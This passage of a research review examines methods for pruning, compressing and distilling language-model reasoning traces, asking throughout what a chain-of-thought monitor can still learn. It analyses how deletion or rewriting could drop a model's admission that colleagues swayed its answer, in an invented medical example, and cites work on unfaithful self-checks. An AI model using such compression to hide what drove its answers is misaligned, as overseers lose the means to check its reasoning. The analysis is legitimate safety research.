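| Qwen3-4B | 0.930 | −0.080 | −0.001 | 0.950 | −0.007 | −0.045 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.932 | −0.064 | +0.011 | 0.951 | −0.001 | −0.043 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.777 | −0.082 | −0.001 | 0.936 | −0.018 | −0.016 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.914 | −0.056 | −0.124 | 0.973 | −0.013 | −0.022 |
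| gpt-oss-20b | 0.872 | −0.060 | −0.129 | 0.876 | −0.052 | −0.026 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.832 | −0.082 | −0.023 | 0.888 | −0.027 | +0.016 |

Li and colleagues' rule scored below random deletion in all twelve comparisons. Across all 36 combinations of model and test, it scored lower in 30, tied to two decimal places in three, and scored higher in three, by at most 0.03. It scored lower on every AIME exam with every model, although Li and colleagues had reported some of their largest savings on competition maths.

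Candussio and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write in their abstract that entropy has no advantage over random pruning in any setting they tested. When they kept 30% of the tokens or fewer, the "keep low" rule put Qwen3-14B 0.07 ahead of random deletion on AIME 2024. But the same rule put gpt-oss-20b 0.28 behind on the same exam, so it would be unreliable.

Their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they resampled individual traces instead of whole questions, and the eight traces of one question tend to succeed or fail together. I therefore wouldn't read much into any single small gap in the table.

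 The consistent direction across six models counts for more.

The re-test also differs from the original experiment in splitting traces into sentences instead of paragraphs, using no markers, and including no DeepSeek model. Li and colleagues had noted that different step boundaries might change the results. Entropy could still work in their original setup, but their results give little reason to expect that once the random control is matched for length.

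### Redundant traces, whatever the rule

Random deletion also did well in absolute terms, scoring above 0.9 for three of the six models on AIME 2025. Two training experiments also suggest that many steps are interchangeable. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), randomly deleting 20% of the steps from DeepSeek-R1's traces before fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on them raised its score on a hard maths benchmark by 5.0% in relative terms. Deleting steps from gpt-oss-120b's traces was much more harmful, so how much text can be removed depends on the model that wrote the trace.

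Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, fine-tuned models on traces pruned by step entropy, by surprisal and by the LLMLingua-2 classifier that TokenSkip uses. Accuracy was similar for all three. They conclude that the rules keep a shared "reasoning backbone", but their overlap figures don't support this very well. When each rule deleted half the steps, 36% of the steps kept by either entropy or the classifier were kept by both. Random deletion would give about 33%. A simpler explanation for the similar accuracy is that it hardly mattered which steps were kept.

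### Why digits make low entropy look useful

Choosing what to keep matters more when pruning single tokens than when pruning whole steps. Candussio and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 0.82 on AIME 2025 when they kept low-entropy tokens, 0.49 when they kept random tokens, and 0.13 when they kept high-entropy tokens. On logic puzzles and science questions, keeping low-entropy tokens had little or no advantage over keeping random ones.

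Candussio and colleagues attribute the difference to digits. Where a number is needed, the model chooses among ten digits instead of thousands of words, and the calculation often determines which one. Many low-entropy tokens in a maths trace are therefore digits, so keeping these tokens preserves the calculation.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect when they deleted about 30% of tokens. Removing the lowest-entropy tokens took out 30% of the mathematical symbols and numbers, while the classifier took out 15%. The model trained on the entropy-pruned traces did worse on maths, but most of the gap disappeared when they stopped deleting mathematical tokens.

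The numbers alone are not enough, however. Qwen3-4B scored 0.05 when given only the number tokens, and 0.00 when Candussio and colleagues gave it low-entropy tokens with the numbers removed. One of their examples asks for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. Given the lowest-entropy tenth of the trace, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered 27. Given only the numbers, it answered 729, even though "27" appeared among them several times.

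Numbers also matter in these tests because a trace usually states its answer before it ends, so a model may only need to find it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, fed gpt-oss-120b its own traces for AIME 2025 and made it answer immediately. It scored 91.3% with the full trace and 73.3% when they masked only the correct answer wherever it appeared. Candussio and colleagues left stated answers in place, so some of the performance they measured probably came from finding the answer in the trace.

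Chen and colleagues also removed every letter from the traces, keeping the digits, symbols and layout, and accuracy fell only to 90.0%. A trace with no words of explanation could therefore still pass an accuracy test.

### Restoring the original internal states

At each layer, a transformer represents each token as an internal state, a long list of numbers that also depends on the preceding tokens. In "Marcus is 21", the state at "21" can encode that this is Marcus's age. If a program deletes "Marcus is" and reruns the model on "21" alone, the new state lacks that context.

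Activation patching separates the two. Candussio and colleagues ran the model on the full trace and saved its internal states at every layer. They then ran it on the shortened trace, but replaced the state at each remaining token with the saved one. The input was still the shortened trace, but the states reflected the deleted words.

The next table shows how much of the trace each rule had to keep to retain 90% of full performance on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models. "Never" means no shortened trace reached 90%.

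| Tokens kept | Text only | With original states |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Never | 9% |
| Low entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Low entropy, no numbers | Never | 70% |
| High entropy | 93% | 78% |

When tokens kept their original states, 10% to 20% of them were enough for nearly full performance, provided they were numbers. Candussio and colleagues take this as evidence that information is spread over the whole trace instead of sitting in a few important tokens. That is a reasonable reading of the two columns, since the same digits fail when their states contain no information from the deleted text. But the information isn't spread evenly, because line breaks and sentence endings did far worse than random tokens even with their original states. The state at a number may also hold the final answer, if the trace had already reached it.

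On GPQA-Diamond, no rule clearly beat random deletion, with or without patching. The rules had less room to differ because a model can often pick the right option without a trace. Chen and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b scored 44% on these questions with no trace and 71% with a full one, so deleting the whole trace would still leave about 62% of its full-trace accuracy.

### What is left for a monitor

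A monitor sees only the text, not the model's states. When only the number tokens are kept, that text is a string of digits that nobody could follow as an argument, yet the model with its states restored answers almost as well as before. High accuracy after shortening therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader can learn anything from the text.

Nobody would deploy this exact arrangement, because it requires the full trace, and Candussio et al. present patching as a diagnostic tool. But a model also uses internal states when it continues its own trace. In the knee case, the state at the final "A" could reflect the colleagues' opinion even if the trace never mentioned them. The experiment can't show how much information a model trained to write short traces would carry in its internal states, because the models in the experiment originally wrote long traces.

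The redundancy that makes random deletion harmless for accuracy does little to protect a disclosure that appears only once. A sample trace in Chen and colleagues' paper states its answer, 70, seven times. If a program deletes each sentence with a probability of 50%, all seven copies disappear in only one of 128 cases. At 80% deletion, at least one copy survives 79% of the time. A single disclosure survives 50% of the time at the lower deletion rate and 20% at the higher one.

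Entropy could do better or worse than that. Under Li and colleagues' rule, as with surprisal, an unusual admission has a good chance of being kept. But if a model regularly defers to its colleagues and always reports this in the same words, that sentence would have low entropy and the rule would delete it early. Mentions of the most habitual influences would then be the first to disappear from the trace. This is a prediction from how the score works, and none of these studies tested it.

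The experiment measured success only by correct answers, so it couldn't have detected the problem anyway. If deleting sentences 4 and 5 of the knee trace led the model to answer C, that would count as an improvement, even though the deletion had removed the only admission that the colleagues had swayed the model.

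## Prune-on-Logic: removing the steps that check the work

Prune-on-Logic sorts steps by their role, which entropy-based deletion ignores, so a developer can delete the steps that check earlier work and keep those that derive the answer. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* to prepare training data for small models, which they believe struggle to learn from the long, self-questioning traces of large ones. They report that models became more accurate when trained on traces with every check removed. This result would be awkward for monitoring, because a model's doubts and changes of mind often appear in its checks.

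### From trace to graph

Prune-on-Logic works as follows:

1. A large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits each training trace into logical steps and connectors. Steps contain calculations, definitions or conclusions. Connectors contain commentary, such as "Now I need to check".
2. The same model links each step to the earlier ones it relies on, then reviews the links. The result is a graph of the argument.
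3. A program finds the steps with exactly one link in and one link out, and scores them.
4. It deletes the lowest-scoring steps, either from the whole trace, from the reasoning steps only, or from the verification steps only.
5. The developer fine-tunes a small model on what is left.

The score uses perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text:

score = perplexity without the step − perplexity with the step

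Before it is fine-tuned, the small model calculates both perplexities over the passage from the step to its successor. If perplexity rises from 4.0 to 4.3 when the step is missing, the score is 0.3. A low score means the text is about as predictable without the step, but removing the step could still affect the answer.

The best results come from deleting every verification step. This needs no ranking, so the results depend on the step labels and not on this score. The prompts in the paper's appendix include instructions to separate steps from connectors and to link them, but neither includes one to identify verification steps.

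That distinction can be hard to draw. In the paper's example, the task is to find the ratio of length to perimeter for a room 19 feet long and 11 feet wide. The original trace works out 19:60, confirms that the ratio can't be simplified, and repeats the calculation. Pruning cuts the trace from 503 tokens to 181, ending it at the first 19:60. The answer is still correct, but checking whether the ratio simplifies is part of solving the problem. For a room 20 feet by 10, a trace pruned this way would stop at 20:60 instead of reducing it to 1:3.

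### Accuracy by type of step

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned two small reasoning models from DeepSeek, one based on Llama (8 billion parameters) and one on Qwen (7 billion). The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks: AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K, the AMC 2023 competition exam, and the mixed reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The first row shows each model's accuracy after fine-tuning on unpruned traces.

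| Deleted from the training traces | Llama-8B accuracy | Llama-8B tokens | Qwen-7B accuracy | Qwen-7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7% | 4,556 | 57.0% | 4,344 |
| All verification steps | 62.9% | 4,295 | 63.0% | 3,931 |
| All reasoning steps | 38.1% | 1,682 | 41.5% | 777 |
| All steps of both kinds | 10.4% | 475 | 18.1% | 462 |
| Only the connectors in verification passages | 31.8% | 4,363 | 30.4% | 4,301 |

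Removing all the checks from the training traces raised accuracy by 5.2 points for Llama and 6.0 for Qwen, but the models' own traces kept 94% and 90% of their length. This saving is small, given that the method cut the room example to about a third of its length. The fine-tuned models probably still wrote many checks, although the paper gives no count. In one sample output, a model trained on traces with every logical step removed still repeats a calculation and adds "Yep, same result".

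The connector result is strange. Llama solved 81.3% of MATH-500 and 28.3% of AIME after this training, about the same as the baseline, but only 2.5% of AMC problems, down from 65.0%. Its score on GSM8K, the easiest of the maths tests, fell from 80.4% to 32.0%. Qwen's scores followed the same pattern. A model that could no longer reason wouldn't keep its scores on the harder tests, so a fault in the answer formatting or the grading seems more likely. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that pruning should target logical steps, and say that connectors have a negligible effect on the model's predictions, but if the figures are correct, connectors have a large effect on AMC and GSM8K scores.

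### A gain or a smaller loss

About three quarters of the improvement from removing checks comes from AMC and AIME, which together have only 100 problems. Llama got 9 more of these right and Qwen got 11 more. The average gives AMC's 40 problems the same weight as the 500 in MATH-500, where the gain was about 3 points.

Partial pruning gave erratic results. At ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, Llama averaged 56.5%, 57.1% and 53.6%, all below the baseline, while Qwen averaged 57.3%, 58.1% and 59.0%, all above it. The paper defines the ratio as the share of steps deleted but also assigns 1.0 to the unpruned baseline, so 0.9 could mean deleting 90% of the checks or 10%. On the first reading, deleting the remaining tenth of the checks raised Llama's accuracy by 9 points. On the second, deleting one tenth lowered it by 4 points. Neither effect is very plausible, and scores more likely vary a good deal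 from one training run to the next.

The baseline may also be low. In the step-entropy experiments, DeepSeek-R1-7B, apparently the same Qwen-based model, scored 88.2% on MATH-500 without further fine-tuning. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues measured 82.8% after fine-tuning on full traces and 86.0% after fine-tuning on traces without checks. The two groups may have tested the model differently, but fine-tuning may have lowered accuracy in both cases, and lowered it less when the traces had no checks.

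The researchers didn't run a control that deleted an equal amount of text at random. Their abstract claims an advantage over token-level methods, but their results tables don't include any of those methods.

### Longer and shorter traces with the same plan

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied checks without changing the traces or the models. Simply comparing long traces with short ones is misleading because a model tends to write more when an attempt is going badly. This is why longer traces from Qwen3-4B were associated with lower accuracy.

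To remove that effect, they sampled each model many times on the same question and paired a shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers masked. The measure was:

difference = accuracy of longer traces − accuracy of shorter traces

On MATH-500, the difference was +1.9 points for DeepSeek's distilled models, the family Prune-on-Logic started from, and −0.5 for 13 reasoning models from other developers. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judging, the figures were +3.2 and −0.7. Models trained on the same base with the same recipe as DeepSeek's showed almost no effect, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to something specific to DeepSeek's released weights. Among models without reasoning training, length made little difference on MATH-500 but helped on GSM8K, where Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points.

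A language model then labeled the extra text in the longer traces without being told which answers were right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when only the longer trace was right than when only the shorter one was. Checking was more common when only the longer trace was right, both for DeepSeek's models and for the independent ones. This is a correlation, because the checks weren't assigned at random. A model might be more likely to write a check when an attempt is already going well.

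A separate experiment supports the view that content matters more than length. Wang and Reid gave six models either concise solutions padded with fluent filler or real reasoning of similar length. The models scored 2 to 25 points higher with the real reasoning. But shortening a model's own traces from about 300 words to 27, while keeping the same operations, had no detectable effect on accuracy in 300 tests. Traces that short leave little room for checks, so this result is more consistent with Prune-on-Logic.

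### Do the results conflict?

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and Reid compared traces written by the same model, whereas Zhao, Yuan and colleagues changed the training data and then let the fine-tuned model generate its own traces. Checks could help a model that writes them but add little when used to train a small model. Both papers tested DeepSeek's distilled models on MATH-500, so the model family and benchmark don't explain the difference. But the length effect was found in the released weights, which Zhao's group had changed by fine-tuning.

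*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with Prune-on-Logic. Kang and colleagues cut traces off after one to six candidate answers had appeared, had the original model write a conclusion, and fine-tuned two chat models on each version. Training on the six-answer version raised accuracy 4.05 points more than training on the one-answer version, even though both contained 28 million tokens and the six-answer version covered only half as many problems. Almost all of the gain (3.75 points) came from better first answers, not from catching mistakes. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra passages show the student model several ways of solving each problem.

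Kang's student models were new to long reasoning, while Zhao's had already been through DeepSeek's training and may have had less to learn from seeing a problem solved twice. Kang's group also removed everything after a certain answer, including complete second solutions, while Zhao's group removed checks wherever they occurred. Either difference could explain the opposite results, as could chance variation in the Prune-on-Logic scores. Kang's experiment is better evidence about training because it held the number of training tokens constant.

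### What a monitor can learn from a check

Most checks do not change the answer. Kang and colleagues examined 3,427 maths traces from each of eight reasoning models, including both models used for Prune-on-Logic. Over 90% of the passages after the first candidate answer only confirmed it. The later passages took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised final accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that 84% to 89% of traces propose only one answer, which the model states five to nine times on average before it stops.

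The exceptions can be informative. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal states, and applied it to DeepSeek-R1's traces for 522 general-knowledge questions. The probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish in 215 of these traces. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracks made up 2.0% of the steps in those 215 traces and 4.5% in the others.

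A written doubt is therefore a fairly weak sign that the model hadn't settled on its answer from the beginning. The abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts is too strong for a ratio of about two to one. A monitor also can't use written doubts to tell when the model changed its answer, because when Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts in the probe's prediction within ten steps of a written doubt, the results varied with the model, the benchmark and the size of the window.

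One of their examples does show the text and the probe changing together. The question is what a line of Python 3 code prints. DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence reached 90%. At step 38 the trace mentions the difference between the versions, and the model corrects its answer. If a developer deleted that passage because it was a checking step, a reader would no longer see why the model dropped its first answer.

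There is also evidence that self-checks can have no effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, changed the numbers in the earlier part of a trace but left a correct self-check in place. Sometimes the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes it ignored the check and gave a wrong one. In the second case, a monitor would see careful verification that had no influence on the result. They also measured the effect of every other kind of step. On competition maths, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, had almost no effect on its answer. Across the models, most such steps were ordinary calculations.

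Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a readout of internal states to find steps that a model wrote after it had apparently settled on its answer. In 314 traces containing such steps, the settled answer never changed during them, partly because the researchers selected steps where the readout barely moved. In a separate, more convincing test, they replaced the text of these steps, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 points.

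Other shortening methods also reduce reflection. *ChainPrune* (2026) counts "invalid reflection" as a fault in a trace, and it saved 28.1% of tokens on maths and programming without losing accuracy. *ThinkPrune* (2025) found that phrases announcing a self-check became slightly rarer under reinforcement learning with a length limit.

### A check that misleads in the knee trace

Sentence 5 of the invented knee trace, "Gout can also make a knee hot and swollen overnight, so A fits", is a check of a sort, since it compares answer A with the findings. It is true, but pseudogout fits those findings just as well, and the sentence leaves out the calcium deposits. By this point the model has already deferred to its colleagues, so the check only justifies a decision it made for another reason. A more elaborate version could mislead a reader further:

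"Let me double-check. The patient is 70, the attack was sudden and only one knee is swollen. All of this is consistent with gout."

But a check could also contain the disclosure:

"Wait, the calcium points to C. I am choosing A only because my colleagues do."

Both passages look like verification, so Prune-on-Logic could delete either. Deleting the first would help a monitor, but deleting the second would hide what determined the answer.

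In the original trace, sentence 4 might count as a check because it reverses sentence 3, or as a connector because it contains no medical reasoning. If the program deleted sentences 4 and 5, the trace would keep 46 of its 72 words (0.64) and jump from "Calcium deposits in the cartilage point to pseudogout (C)" to "The answer is A". A monitor could see that something was missing, but not what. That is better than the earlier greedy-pruning example, which left an argument for gout with no visible gap. A model trained on such traces might learn to leave out the contradiction as well.

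None of these studies added a misleading cue and measured whether removing checks also removed the disclosure. A safer rule to test would delete only the checks that leave the candidate answer unchanged. Kang and colleagues used a language model to find candidate answers, and human reviewers accepted 94% of its extractions, so a program could identify most of the places where an answer changes. In the knee trace, the answer changes from C to A after sentence 3, so the rule would keep sentence 4. The rule wouldn't protect a disclosure in a trace that favours A from the first line.

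## Distilling long traces into short ones: C3oT, DRP and System 2 distillation

Pruning methods can only delete, so a pruned trace consists of whatever words or steps remain. In distillation, a language model can write a new, shorter trace. The usual recipe has three steps:

1. A developer collects long traces or worked solutions that end in the right answer.
2. A second model, the teacher, rewrites each one more briefly. Alternatively, the developer samples several traces for each problem and selects a short one.
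3. The developer fine-tunes the student, the model that should learn to be brief, on the short versions.

TokenSkip ends with the same kind of fine-tuning, but a teacher can also combine steps, reword them and add sentences that weren't in the original trace.

### C3oT: a long and a short solution for every problem

In *C3oT*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the teacher. They gave it a question, a worked solution and the correct answer, and told it to reduce the solution to the key information needed to solve the question, and to add nothing new.

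C3oT started with human-written solutions from two maths datasets and two commonsense datasets. On GSM8K, GPT-4 cut these solutions from an average of 124 tokens to 56. C3oT therefore shortened tidy textbook explanations, not the much longer traces in which a reasoning model tries ideas and drops them.

Each problem appears twice in the training data, once with the long solution and once with the short one. An instruction before the question, called a condition marker, indicates which version the student should write. The instruction for short solutions is "Answer and provide as brief a thought process as possible", and users always give the student this instruction after training.

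The table compares students trained only on long solutions, only on short ones, and on both with C3oT. The share kept is relative to the output of the student trained on long solutions.

| Llama 2 model and test | Accuracy, long only | Accuracy, short only | Accuracy, C3oT | Share kept, C3oT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 37.4% | 31.0% | 36.9% | 0.43 |
| 7B, MathQA | 51.5% | 46.2% | 50.4% | 0.73 |
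| 7B, ECQA (commonsense) | 64.0% | 61.9% | 69.4% | 0.48 |
| 7B, StrategyQA (commonsense) | 69.7% | 67.6% | 72.4% | 0.58 |
| 13B, GSM8K | 48.1% | 42.5% | 47.1% | 0.42 |
| 13B, MathQA | 56.2% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 0.69 |
| 13B, ECQA | 68.9% | 66.8% | 71.9% | 0.45 |
| 13B, StrategyQA | 76.2% | 74.8% | 76.6% | 0.55 |

Training on short solutions alone lowered maths scores by 3 to 6 points, and C3oT recovered most or all of that loss. Its gains on StrategyQA are less impressive than they look, because the test has only 290 questions and the 7B model answered just eight more correctly.

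Kang and colleagues believe that the student learns to reason from the long solutions and then draws on that ability while writing short ones. If so, the student no longer writes out some of the reasoning it learned to do in text. But the C3oT student also saw twice as many examples as the others. When the researchers removed the marker and kept the doubled data, the 7B model's GSM8K accuracy fell to 34.5% and its share kept rose to 0.64, so the marker helps. They don't report training the short-only student for twice as long, which would have shown how much of the gain came from extra practice.

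GPT-4's rewrites keep different parts of a trace than the pruning methods do. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The original solution works out 48/2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. At half the length, GPT-4 wrote that she sold 24 clips in May and 72 altogether. This keeps both results but drops the calculations, so a reader could check it only by solving the problem again. Asked to cut 90%, GPT-4 wrote only "Half. Add". Greedy pruning removes numbers and symbols last.

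Accuracy fell when GPT-4 cut the solutions by much more than half, but some problems need less text than others. Kang and colleagues therefore tried to find the shortest useful version of each solution. They trained models on four fifths of the problems at the strongest compression and tested them on the remaining fifth. If a model solved a problem in at least one of three attempts, they kept the solution at that length. Otherwise they tried the next longer version. The 7B model trained on this selection scored 40.9% on GSM8K with 29% of the length kept, outscoring the student trained on full solutions.

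At its strongest compression, this procedure removed the written solution entirely, so the student learned to skip it on problems it could answer directly. This saves tokens, but a model that can answer the knee question without a trace can also be swayed by its colleagues without one, and a monitor would then have no trace to check for their influence.

### DRP: editing the student's own trace

In DRP, which stands for distilled reasoning pruning, the teacher edits a trace that the student wrote. Jiang, Li and Ferraro (2025), in *DRP*, used GPT-4o as the main teacher and two of DeepSeek's small distilled reasoning models as students. The procedure is:

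1. The student solves a maths problem and writes a long trace.
2. GPT-4o splits the trace into steps that each use one skill, such as division or interpreting a quantity.
3. GPT-4o decides whether to keep each step, delete it, rewrite it more briefly or merge it with its neighbours.
4. GPT-4o turns the edited steps into a fluent explanation in the student's tone.
5. The developer fine-tunes the student on about 8,000 of these explanations.

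| Student and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.7% | 94.1% | 917 | 328 | 0.36 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.4% | 93.0% | 2,486 | 1,781 | 0.72 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 8,674 | 4,966 | 0.57 |
| 7B, AMC 2023 | 31 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 4,845 | 3,258 | 0.67 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.7% | 83.4% | 1,443 | 721 | 0.50 |
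| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 80.4% | 82.0% | 3,276 | 2,122 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 6 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 10,484 | 6,135 | 0.59 |
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 23 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 6,516 | 3,657 | 0.56 |

Few shortening methods do this well on both accuracy and length, but the token counts depend on a cutoff. These models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, so Jiang and colleagues applied a 12,000-token cutoff when calculating the averages. Without it, the original 7B model averages 54,339 tokens on AIME instead of 8,674. They don't report the fine-tuned model's average without the cutoff, so the real saving could be quite different.

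The choice of teacher also matters more than DRP suggests. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, ChatGPT or DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher, the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.4% to between 90.2% and 91.8%, although DRP reports that every teacher tested improved both accuracy and efficiency.

Jiang and colleagues compared DRP with direct distillation, in which the student learns from short solutions that GPT-4o writes itself. These solutions averaged 186 tokens, against 330 for DRP's edited traces. But the student trained on them scored only 88.6% on MATH-500 and wrote more than the DRP student on every test, including 425 tokens against 328 on GSM8K. They conclude that brevity alone isn't enough and that a training trace should match the way the student already reasons.

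In one DRP example, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The student model works out that she reads 0.4 pages a minute, gets 300 minutes and converts them to 5 hours. GPT-4o's own solution instead uses her rate of 24 pages an hour. The DRP version keeps the student's route, which is better for a monitor because the text stays closer to something the student did.

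Even so, GPT-4o wrote some of the words. The student's trace began with "First, I need to determine Joy's reading rate", but the DRP version begins with "Okay, let's calculate the time", a chatty opening that GPT-4o added to match the student's tone. After this kind of training, phrases that sound like spontaneous thought may be partly another model's imitation of it.

### Self-training on the shortest correct answers

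Munkhbat and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fine-tune a model on its own solutions instead of using a rewriter. The model solves each training problem several times, and a program keeps the shortest correct solution. To get shorter candidates, they also show the model concise worked examples. The combined method reduced output by 30% on average on GSM8K and MATH across five model families, while average accuracy stayed about the same.

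This method selects the shortest trace that the model itself wrote before reaching a correct answer. No other model writes the explanation, so the training text is at least something the model used or could have used.

It also reduces a problem that *Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) raises about fine-tuning on compressed traces in general. The training traces are fixed and may differ from what the student later writes on its own. A model's own samples should differ less, at least at the start of training.

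But choosing the shortest solution can still remove disclosures. Suppose a model's traces for one question are all the same length except for a 17-token disclosure, which 80% of them contain. With eight samples, the chance that at least one lacks the disclosure is:

1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83

The shortest trace would then lack the disclosure 83% of the time, even though most of the model's traces include it. But long traces often differ by hundreds of tokens for other reasons, so a 17-token difference would rarely determine which is shortest. The effect should be stronger on easy questions with short traces.

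As with TokenSkip, keeping only correct answers would also remove disclosures from traces in which a cue led to a wrong answer.

### ConMax: training the rewriter

Asking a model to compress a trace doesn't ensure that it keeps the useful parts. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ConMax*, therefore train the compressor by reinforcement learning, then use its output for ordinary fine-tuning of a student. The compressor's reward is:

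reward = average log P(answer tokens | question, short trace) + β × average log P(short-trace tokens | question)

A separate reasoning model, which doesn't change during training, calculates both probabilities. The first term is high if the short trace still leads to the correct answer. The second, weighted by β, is high if the trace reads like something the reasoning model would write. The reward doesn't penalize length, so the pressure to shorten comes from the compressor's instructions.

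These are the same two quantities as in greedy pruning's joint objective, except that ConMax averages them over tokens instead of summing them. ConMax can also write new text to increase them, whereas greedy pruning can only delete text.

Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter compressor on about 6,500 maths traces and used it to shorten about 9,000 others. They then fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 chat models on the shortened traces. The table gives averages over four maths and science benchmarks and one graduate-level science benchmark. "Prompt only" means the compressor received instructions but no reinforcement learning.

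| Student | No fine-tuning | Full traces | ConMax | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, accuracy | 32.6% | 36.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% |
| 3B, tokens | 750 | 6,075 | 4,238 | 1,111 |
| 7B, accuracy | 45.1% | 54.2% | 53.5% | 38.1% |
| 7B, tokens | 765 | 8,603 | 4,906 | 1,036 |
| 14B, accuracy | 48.6% | 61.1% | 59.6% | 43.6% |
| 14B, tokens | 748 | 6,481 | 4,593 | 1,070 |

The abstract's main claim, a 43% saving with a 0.7-point loss of accuracy, applies only to the 7B model. The other two models saved about 30%. Prompting alone produced such poor training data that every student ended up less accurate than before fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues say models tend to confuse conciseness with simplification. But the prompt-only students wrote at most about a quarter as much as the ConMax students, so we can't tell from this comparison which compressor would be better at the same length.

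*Compress-Distill* (2026) reports a clearer loss of accuracy with larger teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120b. Students trained on full traces were always more accurate than those trained on compressed ones. For students with 9 billion parameters, compression lowered accuracy by about 3 to 5 points but made token use roughly five to ten times as efficient.

ConMax's reward favors dropping a disclosure for two reasons. First, as with greedy pruning, the answer may be just as likely without it, because the cue is still in the question. Second, an unusual disclosure lowers the average log probability in the reward's second term. Suppose a 200-token trace averages −0.30. Adding a 17-token disclosure that averages −1.50 lowers the whole trace's average to −0.39. The compressor could therefore raise its reward by replacing the disclosure with a routine medical remark.

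### What rewriting adds that deletion does not

Rewriting a pruned trace connects the remaining steps in complete sentences, which are easier for the student model to learn from and more pleasant to read. But a good rewrite also removes the awkward gaps that could have alerted a monitor that something was missing.

The invented knee trace shows the difference. When a program deleted sentences 4 and 5, the trace jumped from evidence for pseudogout to answer A. Suppose instead that GPT-4 receives the whole trace and answer A, with C3oT's instruction to keep only what is needed to solve the question. It might write:

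"Sudden swelling of one hot knee at 70 fits gout, which can develop overnight. The answer is A."

This takes 18 words instead of 72, a ratio of 0.25. It omits the disclosure and the calcium deposits, and leaves no visible jump in the reasoning. DRP's teacher could also merge sentences 4 and 5 into "Gout fits the overnight swelling and is also what most colleagues favour". This still mentions the colleagues, but presents their view as agreeing with a medical judgement instead of causing it. A deletion method couldn't produce this sentence because it can't add "also".

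DRP's split by skill might make this more likely, because its prompt calls for one mathematical skill per step and deferring to colleagues isn't a mathematical skill. GPT-4o would have to label that step somehow and then decide whether the solution needs it.

Fine-tuning teaches the student to reproduce the rewritten text by minimising:

loss = −Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens)

The loss measures only how well the student predicts the teacher's words, not whether those words describe how the student reaches its answer. A student could therefore choose A because of its colleagues but write a fluent case for gout that it learned from the teacher and that doesn't describe its own process. This argument is based on the training objective, and none of these papers tests it.

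The student writes its trace before the answer and reads each token as it continues, so steps it learned by imitation may still become the method it actually uses. In the Joy problem, a student that writes "0.4 pages per minute" probably uses that number in the next calculation, whoever first chose the wording.

Some of the results support this reply. In *Compress-Distill*, students trained without any reasoning did consistently worse than those trained on compressed traces, so the short text helped. DRP's smaller model gained 12.7 points on GSM8K, which also suggests that it used what it had learned to write.

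The reply is strongest for steps that the student needs to get the answer right. It is weaker for the knee question, which a capable model may be able to answer without a trace, so the medical argument may have no effect on the answer. If the student did rely on that argument, the colleagues' opinion would have less influence, and the missing disclosure would matter less.

A researcher could distinguish these cases by changing a step in the student's trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues ran this kind of test in their study of self-checks by changing numbers. The C3oT and DRP papers report no such test.

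### When compressed teacher traces failed

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, describe an attempt at distillation that went badly wrong. (*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* came from a different Zeng.) They shortened the teachers' traces with a filter, not a rewriter. It scores each token by how its log probability compares with the rest of the response:

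score = (log P(token) − mean) / standard deviation

The filter removes text with low scores, where the model was less certain than usual. Surprisal pruning does the opposite and keeps unexpected tokens.

The teachers were Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The students, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, were already good reasoning models. The table shows average accuracy over four maths benchmarks.

| Student | Before | After filtered Phi-4 traces | After filtered Qwen traces |
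|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1% | 28.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5% | 31.0% | 25.4% |

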